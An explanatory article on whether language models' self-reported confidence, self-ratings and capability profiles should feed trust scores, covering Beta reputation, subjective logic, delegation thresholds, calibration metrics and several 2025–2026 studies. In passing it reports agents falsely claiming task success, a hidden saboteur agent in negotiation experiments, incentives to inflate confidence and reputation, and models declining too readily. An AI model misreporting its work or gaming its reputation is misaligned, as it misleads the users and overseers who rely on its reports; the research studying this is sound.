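# Using language models' self-assessments to decide how far to trust them

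## Trust models, self-assessments and the ways to test them

A self-assessment is a report that an AI system gives about its own answers, work or abilities. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and AI agents, produce self-assessments when users ask how sure they are of an answer, how good the code they just wrote is, or which kinds of task they can handle. Some users then decide by feel how far to rely on the system. Others use a trust model, a rule that turns evidence about a system into an estimate of its reliability or a decision about how far to rely on it. The number this rule produces, usually between 0 and 1, is the system's trust score.

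Researchers disagree about whether self-assessments belong in that evidence. Some would make them a component of the score, some would leave them out, and some would include them only after testing them against outcomes. Most of the tools these researchers use are older than language models. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, trace the effort to formalise trust in software back to at least the 1990s, and much of the mathematics comes from online marketplaces. AI agents, like people, must decide how far to trust an agent when they hand it a task, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) covers both cases.

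### Trust and trustworthiness

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025) defines trust as a user's willingness to use a system's results in their own decisions, and trustworthiness as how the system functions on a particular task for a particular user's needs. It recommends that users match their trust in a model to its trustworthiness. Users over-rely on a model when they follow it on tasks they would have done better themselves, and under-rely on it when they ignore it on tasks it would have done better.

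*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people who used language-model agents as daily assistants, separates trust as an attitude from reliance as behaviour. Experiments often blur this distinction. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow a system's predictions. Trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, but a user who accepts every answer from an excellent system out of habit produces the same count as one who has good reasons. Researchers therefore typically vary how trustworthy the system is and measure whether reliance changes with it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, focuses less on average levels of trust than on whether users recognise the situations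 in which a system is reliable and adapt to them.

The word "trust" also covers both an estimate and a decision. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls the estimate "reliability trust" and the decision "decision trust", and illustrates the difference with an old rope. In a fire drill, a person who thinks the rope might snap refuses to climb down it from a third-floor window. In a real fire, the same person uses the rope because staying is worse, even though their estimate of its strength hasn't changed. Most trust scores are estimates and don't include the stakes, which are also needed to make a decision.

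### Three kinds of self-assessment

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, that a particular answer or task attempt is correct. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 corresponds to a pure guess. Each graded answer gives some evidence of how accurate the model's stated confidence is.

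A self-rating is a model's judgement of the quality of its finished work, such as a coding agent's grade of 8 out of 10 for a program it wrote. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares a related kind of self-assessment, an agent's claim that it completed its task, with an independently verified outcome. A grade is harder to check than a claim of completion because the checker needs a standard of quality, and people can disagree about that standard.

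A capability profile is a model's general description or scoring of what it can do, not tied to one answer. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents find one another and cooperate, has each agent publish an "AgentCard" that advertises its skills. Hu and Rong classify these cards as self-proclaimed because the agent describes itself and nobody outside verifies the description. No single outcome can refute such a profile, so testing it takes a set of tasks for every skill listed.

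Jøsang uses an example to distinguish two kinds of trust. Alice needs her car serviced and asks Bob, who recommends a mechanic named Eric. Alice has "referral trust" in Bob's ability to recommend mechanics, which leads her to have "functional trust" in Eric's ability to repair cars. Jøsang records these as separate relationships even when one party fills both roles. Self-assessment is peculiar because the same party does fill both roles, as when a mechanic recommends himself. A model's record at doing tasks is therefore at best weak evidence of how well it reports on them, so a user who wants to rely on both its work and its self-assessments has to check each separately.

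### Scores from a track record

A system's track record is its checked successes and failures on past tasks. The simplest score is the share of successes, so 14 successes and 6 failures give 14/20, or 0.70. This score is unreliable for short records, because one success in one attempt gives a perfect score.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a remedy for electronic commerce, where buyers had to judge strangers. They put a probability distribution over the unknown success rate. Before any evidence arrives, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then turns *r* successes and *s* failures into a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates, with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. The trust score is the mean of that curve:

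score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A system with 14 successes and 6 failures scores 15/22, or about 0.68, as if every system started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A system with no record scores 0.5, and one success raises that to 0.67. With 140 successes and 60 failures, ten times the record in the first example, the score is 0.698, close to the observed success rate of 0.7.

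The number 0.68 does not reveal how much evidence stands behind it. Subjective logic, a calculus that Jøsang developed, keeps this visible. It expresses trust as an "opinion" with four parts: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which sum to 1, and a base rate *a*, the probability that applies before there is any evidence. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, who use the logic to track trust through neural networks, compute the parts from the record as follows, where *W* is the weight of the starting assumption and normally equals 2:

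*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

The same 14 successes and 6 failures give a belief of 14/22 = 0.636, a disbelief of 6/22 = 0.273 and an uncertainty of 2/22 = 0.091. Adding the uncertainty, weighted by the base rate, to the belief gives a single probability, *b* + *a*·*u* = 0.636 + 0.5 × 0.091 = 0.682. This equals the Beta score because half of *W* = 2 is the 1 that the Beta formula adds to the successes.

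An opinion also shows how much evidence lies behind the expected value. With 140 successes and 60 failures, the expected value hardly changes, but uncertainty drops from 0.091 to 0.010. At cold start, when a system has no track record in the domain, uncertainty is 1 and the expected value equals the base rate. Jøsang suggests that newcomers could receive the average reputation of the whole community as their base rate. A base rate of 0.8 would give the system in the example a score of 0.80 with no results and 0.71 after its 20 results. Any information used to set the base rate therefore has the most influence when there are the fewest results to check it against, and its influence fades as results accumulate. The logic also has an operation for second-hand opinions, called discounting. If the listener only partly trusts the source, discounting reduces the belief and disbelief that the source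 passed on and adds the difference to uncertainty.

Designers of language-model agents have adopted these rules. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran repeated negotiations among five agents, one of which secretly worked to prevent agreement. After each game, every agent counted good and bad observations about the others, such as a compromise that another party confirmed, and ordinary code turned the counts into a Beta score that gave older games less weight. The scores reliably identified the saboteur in every condition. Agents without guidance on how to use the scores did not reach significantly better outcomes, but explicit guidance raised agreement rates by up to 23 percentage points. This illustrates the gap between reliability trust and decision trust, since the unguided agents had good estimates but their decisions did not follow from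 them.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) bases its trust score on the share of successes. To be more cautious in high-stakes decisions, it instead uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which for 14 successes in 20 is 0.48 rather than 0.70. The score also moves back toward 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so 0.70 becomes 0.60 after a month without new results.

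The same design never carries trust from one domain to another, so an agent with a good record in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) explains that a single global score is valid only if an agent is equally trustworthy at everything, which is false for specialised agents. Using evidence from related skills would reduce the data needed, but it would also let an agent use a reputation earned in one skill to gain unearned trust in another. With strict separation, every agent faces the cold-start problem again in each new domain.

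### The delegation threshold

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, work out how high the chance of success must be before handing a task to an AI pays better than doing it oneself. Let success be worth *r* (here a value, no longer a count of successes). Doing the task oneself costs effort *e* and always succeeds. Delegating costs a smaller fee *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. Doing the task oneself then yields *r* − *e*, and delegating yields *p*·*r* − *c* on average, so delegation pays when

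*p*·*r* − *c* > *r* − *e*, that is, when *p* > 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*

Suppose success is worth 10, doing a task oneself costs 5 and delegating it costs a fee of 2.5. Doing the task oneself then nets 5, and delegating it nets 10*p* − 2.5 on average, where *p* is the system's probability of success. The two are equal at *p* = 0.75, which is the delegation threshold. The system with 14 successes and 6 failures has a score of 0.68, which is below the threshold, and delegating to it nets about 4.3.

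The simple formula leaves out factors that change the threshold. It falls to 0.65 if the user's own attempts succeed only nine times in ten, and rises to 0.875 if a failed delegation does further damage worth 10. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes such terms in its model, along with the cost of checking the output, and gives the worker and the institution separate losses from failure. The two can thus have different thresholds for the same system without either misjudging it.

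The threshold applies to the task at hand, while a track record gives an average over past tasks. Suppose that ten of the twenty tasks were easy and the system got nine of them right, and that ten were hard and it got five right. The average is 0.70, so a user who sees only the average delegates nothing and nets 5 per task, compared with 4.5 for delegating everything. A user who could tell the tasks apart would delegate the easy ones, do the hard ones personally, and net 5.75. Stated confidence that was high on the easy tasks and low on the hard ones would let the user do this. A track record alone would be enough only if someone had already sorted the tasks by difficulty.

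### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Whether a model's stated confidence can guide how far to trust it depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how much higher stated confidence is on correct answers than on wrong ones.

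The table compares three hypothetical models on the same twenty tasks. All three get the same fourteen right and differ only in the confidence they report. The last row assumes a user who takes that confidence at face value and delegates whenever it exceeds 75%.

| | Number of answers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, right answer | 9 | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Easy task, wrong answer | 1 | 70% | 90% | 85% |
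| Hard task, right answer | 5 | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| Hard task, wrong answer | 5 | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| Expected calibration error | | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC (discrimination) | | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| User's net gain per task | | 5.00 | 5.75 | 4.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of miscalibration. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Model C gives fourteen answers at 95%, all right, for a gap of 0.05, and six at 85%, all wrong, for a gap of 0.85, so its ECE is 0.29. That result depends on the choice of bins. Ten equal bins separate the two groups, but five put them both in the bin from 80% to 100%, where average confidence is 92% and accuracy is 70%, so the ECE falls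 to 0.22. In real data, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that going from fifteen bins to ten lowered the ECE of one confidence signal from 0.050 to 0.034.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability of winning a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties count as half a win, so a useless signal scores 0.5.

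Model A always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But it reports the same number for right and wrong answers, so all 84 possible bets are ties. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to explain why calibration does not guarantee discrimination. For a user, the reports add nothing to the model's track record. A user with a threshold of 0.75 would never delegate, and one with a threshold of 0.65 would always delegate, whatever the task.

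Model C has the opposite fault. Its numbers are far too high on its failures, and a user who believes them delegates everything and ends up worse off than with no report. But it ranks its answers perfectly, so after checking enough of them the user can learn that "95%" from this model means right and "85%" means wrong. Reinterpreting the numbers this way is called recalibration. Delegating only at 95% would then net 6.75 per task, more than with Model B, provided that the pattern holds on new tasks. Recalibration could not make Model A's reports useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) regards AUROC as less useful for deployment because it ignores the level of the numbers. That seems right for users who must take a report at face value, but much less so for those who can compare it with outcomes.

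The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Model A's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A standard decomposition, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, splits the score into the inherent unpredictability of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution, which is higher when the confidence levels sort answers into groups with different success rates. Unpredictability is 0.21 for all three models in the table. Model A has no miscalibration penalty and zero resolution. Model B has a resolution of 0.04. Model C has the highest possible resolution, 0.21, but its miscalibration penalty is slightly larger. Models A and C therefore have nearly the same score for unrelated reasons, and nobody can tell from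 the Brier score alone which of them could be repaired.

Brier scores from different sets of tasks are also hard to compare. A model that always reports its accuracy *p* as its confidence scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and less than 0.05 at 95%. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare their results with 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and reporting 25% each time. A Brier score of 0.10 would be good on their questions but poor for a system that is right 95% of the time.

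Ghosh and colleagues measured something close to Model A in practice. They tested small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with at most seven billion parameters, and compared the models' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models were right on about 28% of these questions, and their stated confidence, once calibrated, stayed close to that figure. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never exceeded 50%. This shows that stated confidence can have a low ECE even when it hardly varies. Because the models were small, the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

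The Brier score has one more property that matters for self-assessment: it rewards a truthful report. Suppose that a model's true chance of being right is *p* and that it reports *q*. With probability *p* the squared difference is (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is *q*², so the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*²
= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on the report. The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the truthful report has the lowest expected score. Reporting 90% when the true chance is 50% raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.41. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy for every answer, even if it has better information about individual answers. The Brier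 score guarantees that truthful reporting is best only when the reporter's payoff depends on that score alone. In the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, the agent collects its fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not the task succeeds, so the algebra gives no reason to expect a truthful report.

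## The view that self-assessment should be part of the trust score

Some researchers want self-assessment in the trust score because they think measuring outcomes alone leaves something out. *A Conceptual Framework for Simulated Self-Assessment and Meta-Evaluation of Generative AI Models* (Yotov, Hadzhikoleva and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed version of this view. It starts from the observation that benchmarks measure only what a model produces, not whether the model's description of its abilities fits its performance. Many people who choose a model for research rely on personal experience or a few improvised tests, and so risk accepting a well-phrased answer that is wrong.

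The team hypothesizes that a model without consciousness can still describe itself in a way that is structured and stable enough to measure. It does not claim that models introspect. A self-description can also be more specific than an overall success rate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave itself 0.90 for its use of terminology but only 0.60 for the validity of its sources, a difference that matters to a user who needs citations. Asking a model to assess itself also takes little effort, which helps most when there is not yet any record of its performance.

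### From questions to a profile

The framework turns a model's answers about itself into a capability profile. The team selected five problems it could measure from 23 that recur in the literature on generative AI: hallucination (presenting invented or false content as fact), out-of-date knowledge, handling of formal structures such as formulas and tables, validity of cited sources, and precision of terminology. The model scores itself from 0 to 1 on each, and a higher score always means more reliable.

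The team wrote ten questions for each criterion and built 300 tests by drawing one question per criterion at random. Each test ran in a fresh session. The profile was the average over the 300 sessions. The standard deviation, which measures how far single answers stray from the average, served as a consistency check. A standard deviation of up to 0.10 counted as high consistency, and 0.15 or more as low reliability. GPT-4o's standard deviations ranged from 0.04 for terminology to 0.11 for sources.

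The model then responded to 15 statements adapted from psychological research on how well people know their own minds. Ten of them concern awareness of limits, such as knowing when it is likely to generate incorrect information. GPT-4o's answers to these averaged about 0.63, where "yes" counts as 1 and "partially" as 0.5. The other five are boasts, such as never making mistakes with tables or formulas. GPT-4o rejected every boast in all 25 sessions, so it scored 1.00 on that part, which raised its overall score to 0.756. Yotov and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages claims of infallibility, not to honesty in the human sense. Their caution is justified, since a program that answered "no" to every boast would score equally well on them.

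The team gave each model 100 tasks from fields including physics, mathematics, computer science and economics, and marked the answers on the same five criteria to compare the profile with actual performance. The hallucination score is the share of checkable statements that are true, so 20 false statements in 100 give 0.80. The scores for sources, terms and formal elements are also the share that is correct. For up-to-date knowledge, the team divided the average age of the cited sources by five years (ten in slower fields) and subtracted the result from 1. It then averaged the absolute differences between self-scores and external scores. The team considered a mean gap of up to 0.15 acceptable calibration, reasoning that psychologists commonly regard a deviation of about 15% as meaningful.

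### The index

Yotov and colleagues combine the five scores into a "metacognitive self-assessment index" because an ordinary average can hide a dangerous weakness. A model that scores 0.2 for hallucination and 1 for everything else averages 0.84, which is higher than a model that scores 0.7 on all five, although most users would be safer with the second model.

The index treats a profile of *n* scores as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space and compares it with the ideal profile, in which every score is 1. It multiplies three quantities: the length of the arrow, the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the ideal, and the lowest score. The length is the square root of the sum of squared scores. The cosine is the sum of the scores divided by (length × √*n*). When the two are multiplied, the length cancels:

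index = length × [sum / (length × √*n*)] × lowest score = (sum / √*n*) × lowest score

With five criteria, √*n* is 2.236, and the index works out as follows.

| Profile | Average | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.84 | 4.2 / 2.236 × 0.2 | 0.376 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.70 | 3.5 / 2.236 × 0.7 | 1.096 |
| GPT-4o: (0.8, 0.65, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.73 | 3.65 / 2.236 × 0.6 | 0.979 |

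The index ranks the even profile far above the one with the severe weakness, as the team intended. (The paper prints 0.378 for the uneven profile, a small slip.) But the angle, which was meant to reward balance, cancels out, so the index penalises imbalance only through the lowest score. The paper does not discuss this effect, which gives the profiles (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1) and (0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) the same score of 0.912, although the second is much more even.

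The scale is also awkward for a trust score. The maximum is √*n*, so a model that scores 0.7 on everything gets 1.096 with five criteria and 1.55 with ten. Dividing by √*n* removes this dependence on the number of criteria and leaves the average score times the lowest score, which is 0.44 for GPT-4o. This result is between 0 and 1 but isn't a probability of success, so a user can't compare it with a delegation threshold such as 0.75. It can be used to rank models, but users need a different measure to decide whether to delegate a particular task.

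### How the profiles compared with performance

The team tested three OpenAI models. The table gives their self-scores and external scores, and applies the index to both.

| | Hallucination | Up-to-date knowledge | Formal structures | Sources | Terminology | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, self | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.474 |
| GPT-3, external | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.416 |
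| GPT-3.5, self | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| GPT-3.5, external | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.779 |
| GPT-4o, self | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4o, external | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.993 |

The mean gaps are 0.04 for GPT-3, 0.06 for GPT-3.5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, all far below the limit. The self-scores also rank the three models correctly. These results are the best evidence for the framework, and they are surprisingly good for anyone who expects models to greatly overrate themselves.

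The limit of 0.15 is still too loose to show much. A program that reported 0.6 on every criterion for every model would pass each time, with mean gaps of 0.138 for GPT-3, 0.046 for GPT-3.5 and 0.140 for GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5, its gap would be smaller than that of the model's own profile, which is 0.058 before rounding. The other two models' profiles did clearly better than the constant, which suggests that they contain some real information about average performance. But GPT-3.5's profile would also have passed for GPT-4o, with a gap of 0.12.

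Small gaps can still matter for the index, because it multiplies everything by the lowest score. All three models rated themselves lowest on sources. In the external marking, only GPT-3 scored lowest on sources, while GPT-3.5 scored lowest on formal structures and GPT-4o on up-to-date knowledge.

On that last criterion, GPT-4o's two scores, 0.65 and 0.60, are close but measure different things. The self-assessment rates how current the model's knowledge is, while the external score measures the age of the sources the model cites. A good answer about an old theorem, for example, may cite old books.

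Newer models, which often judge their own capabilities poorly, have long since replaced all three, so the small gaps may not carry over.

### Agreement on average and knowledge of single errors

A more basic problem is that the profile would not show which statements are false, even if every gap between the model's ratings and the markers' were zero. GPT-4o rated its factual reliability at 0.80, and so did the markers. A user who reads 100 of its factual statements can therefore expect about 20 to be false, but the profile gives all 100 the same 0.80.

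Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe this as the difference between knowing the average error rate (calibration) and knowing which answers are errors (discrimination). They simulate a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence is well calibrated but has an AUROC of only 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers, a user would also have to discard 52% of the correct ones. A fixed profile does not allow even this wasteful filtering, because it gives the user no reason to discard one answer and keep another.

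Yotov and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They write that self-assessment reflects patterns in language and changes with the wording of the question, and that a model may remain confident about references it has invented. They conclude that self-assessment should be an auxiliary indicator whose validity depends on external checks. They also suggest including self-assessments with a model's responses so that a system could adjust its confidence or warn the user.

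This reply makes the position more defensible but reduces the profile's effect on the trust score. A self-assessment that sets the base rate hardly changes the score once somebody has marked 100 tasks. With 70 successes and 30 failures, raising the base rate from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score only from 0.696 to 0.704. The profile would matter more in a field where nobody has marked any tasks, but the study compared profiles with performance only on tasks that the team had marked.

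### Stable answers can be wrong

The consistency check over 300 sessions cannot fill this gap, because several studies have found that models' self-assessments can be consistent without being accurate. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to cope with demands. The answers were highly stable, even when the researchers shuffled the questions. Yet some models with low scores performed accurately, and some with high scores wrote weaker summaries.

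Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this on a larger scale. The questions concerned behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, so a poor result could not be blamed on a questionnaire designed for humans. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times, with very consistent results. Contreras then compared these self-descriptions with 151 people's ratings of the models' actual responses. The average correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the human raters rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only self-reported verbosity correlated moderately with the ratings, at 0.40, and that estimate was uncertain because there were only 25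 models.

These are traits of style, not error rates, so the study doesn't contradict the small gaps at Plovdiv and Sofia. It does show that consistency alone isn't evidence of accuracy. It also shows that the result of an external check can depend on who does the marking. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A team that used models as markers to save money might have concluded that the self-descriptions were sound, but Yotov and colleagues used human markers.

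The way researchers ask may also matter. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that self-reports match behaviour in some cases but not others, and notes that earlier studies gave models the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions. Its experiments with 11 models vary whether the two share a session and how specific the questions are. The Plovdiv and Sofia questions were general, and the models answered them in separate sessions from the tasks. A supporter of self-assessment could reasonably reply that a fairer test would ask about a particular answer immediately after the model gives it.

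### Self-assessments of single answers

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' self-ratings predict failure, using 12 models and 38 tasks in eight domains, from coding to understanding people. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10. Three ratings concern competence (how much effort the model spent, how well it understood the problem and how able it was to solve it), three concern feelings and motives (pleasantness, self-esteem and whether the task served its goals), and the seventh is ordinary confidence. The list comes from cognitive appraisal theory, which describes how people evaluate a situation along several dimensions. The researchers take no position on whether a model really expends effort or monitors itself.

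Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted correctness as well as confidence did, or better, while ratings of feelings added little. On the standard tasks, each model's best single rating had an AUROC 10.1 percentage points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 8.4 points higher for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. This is partly because models overuse the top of the confidence scale. They gave the maximum of 10 in 37.3% of confidence ratings, but reported the minimum effort in only 6.0% of effort ratings.

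Those gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked each model's best rating after seeing the results, while a user has to choose beforehand. In a comparison across 17 categories of task, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.664. Using effort for every category raised the average to 0.682, and using the best rating for each category raised it to 0.710. The best choice depends heavily on the task. Effort beat confidence on procedural tasks such as debugging (0.769 against 0.681) but did much worse on questions of factual knowledge (0.683 against 0.825), where ability was best. Effort is probably a poor guide to recall because a model can produce a wrong date as easily as a right one.

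The advantage over confidence also varies among the stronger models. In domain-by-domain comparisons, confidence was most often the best rating for GPT-5.2 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Choosing the best rating for each category improved on confidence by less than one point for GPT-5.2 mini, but by up to 11 points for Claude.

Combining the ratings worked better, provided the weights came from data. On the hard tasks, a statistical model trained on checked answers raised the three proprietary models' AUROC by 10.7 points over confidence alone, while a plain average of the seven ratings lowered it by 11 points. This casts doubt on an index that gives every criterion equal weight before multiplying by the lowest. Yotov and colleagues let users weight the criteria by application, but they propose setting the weights by judgement, whereas the successful combinations here learned them from outcomes.

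Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested the ratings in a practical setting, where each model could decline hard questions. In separate runs, the model first rated its confidence, its effort, its ability or all three. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on the questions it chose to answer.

| | Must answer | May decline | Rates confidence first | Rates effort first | Rates confidence, effort and ability first |
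|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |

Claude and DeepSeek improved considerably, while nearly all of GPT-5.2 mini's gain came from being allowed to decline. Gemini hardly changed even though its ratings contained useful information, so it apparently did not use them. Higher accuracy can also come from declining too much. DeepSeek was most accurate after rating all three, but its score on a combined measure of how many failures it avoided and how many of its refusals were justified was 0.479, down from 0.546 when it rated effort alone.

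So self-assessments of single answers can carry information that a profile lacks, but it is less clear that this information is about the model itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models, rate how difficult each question would be for a language model. They then measured how much each self-rating improved a prediction of correctness, on a scale where a total of 0.2 counts as an excellent fit. On the standard tasks, self-rated effort added 0.088 when they controlled for the length of the question and answer, but only 0.008 when they controlled for Claude's difficulty rating. The remaining improvement was still statistically significant for most models, and they see it as preliminary support for some deeper form of self-monitoring. However, it is small, and a user could get most of the same information by asking another model how hard the question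 is.

Moran and Whiting (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. A model's self-assessment predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. These self-assessments can still help a user decide which tasks to delegate, as in the earlier example of ten easy and ten hard tasks. But they offer little basis for choosing between models, which is what the Plovdiv and Sofia framework is meant to help users do.

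## The view that self-reported confidence should not count

If a model's self-assessments contain little information about that model in particular, users may do better to ignore them and rely on what others can check, such as graded outcomes or signed records. Supporters of this view point out that a model loses nothing by reporting high confidence, and that an agent paid for each task has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

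False reports do occur. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* studied five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks by re-running the benchmark's own grader on the saved outputs. Every model claimed success on some runs that the grader confirmed as failures, though these results do not show that the agents knew their claims were false. The paper also cites a study in which language models tried to detect false claims of success. They relied on confident wording, and none of the setups had an AUROC above 0.65.

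Designers who don't want to base trust on self-reports disagree about how much of them to discard. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab ignore stated confidence completely (*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*). Dixon (2026) records it but gives it no direct influence on decisions (*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*). Hu and Rong use an agent's description of itself only to decide whether to examine the agent more closely.

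### A shared memory that ignores stated confidence

Teams of AI agents often share a store of facts, and two agents may write different values for the same entry, such as a delivery date. A common rule, last-write-wins, keeps the later value. Jlassi and colleagues replace it with a resolver made of ordinary code, with no language model in the decision, so an auditor can replay each decision and get the same result. Agents report their confidence with every claim, and the resolver stores it for audit but never uses it. Instead, it gives each claim a score from 0 to 1:

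score = (recency + verified evidence + historical trust) / 3

Recency starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default. Historical trust is the agent's checked success rate in that domain. The evidence value depends on the kind of support, and the resolver multiplies it by the support's relevance. Confirmed user input counts as 1.00, a database record as 0.90, the output of a tool as 0.85, a document as 0.75, a bare claim by an agent as 0.30, and unsigned evidence as 0.10. If the two claims' scores differ by less than 0.05, the resolver keeps both, with the older one active and the newer one pending. Otherwise, the claim with the higher score wins.

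The resolver therefore gives some weight to an agent's unsupported claim but none to the agent's stated confidence. Suppose an agent with a trust score of 0.70 makes a new claim without evidence, and the claim contradicts a day-old database record from an equally trusted agent. The new claim scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.70)/3 = 0.67 and the record scores (0.50 + 0.90 + 0.70)/3 = 0.70, so the resolver keeps both, whether the agent reported 55% or 99% confidence. If the agent had attached signed output from a tool, its claim would have scored 0.85 and replaced the record.

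A weakness of equal weights is that being recent can make up for having no evidence. After three days, the record's recency is 0.125 and its score is 0.575, so a new claim with no evidence replaces it. Jlassi and colleagues present these weights as a default and acknowledge that their tests do not show that they are the best choice.

The lower bound that the design uses for high-stakes decisions comes from the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927. It is roughly the lowest true success rate that is still compatible with the record:

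lower bound = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) − *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96. For 18 successes in 20 attempts, the bound is (0.900 + 0.096 − 0.163)/1.192, or about 0.70. For 180 in 200, it is 0.85. With a delegation threshold of 0.75, a user who relied on the bound would wait for the longer record, even though the success rate is 0.90 in both cases.

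The bound accounts for luck but not for an agent choosing its own tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. If all 20 tasks were easy, even 0.70 could be far too high for a hard task.

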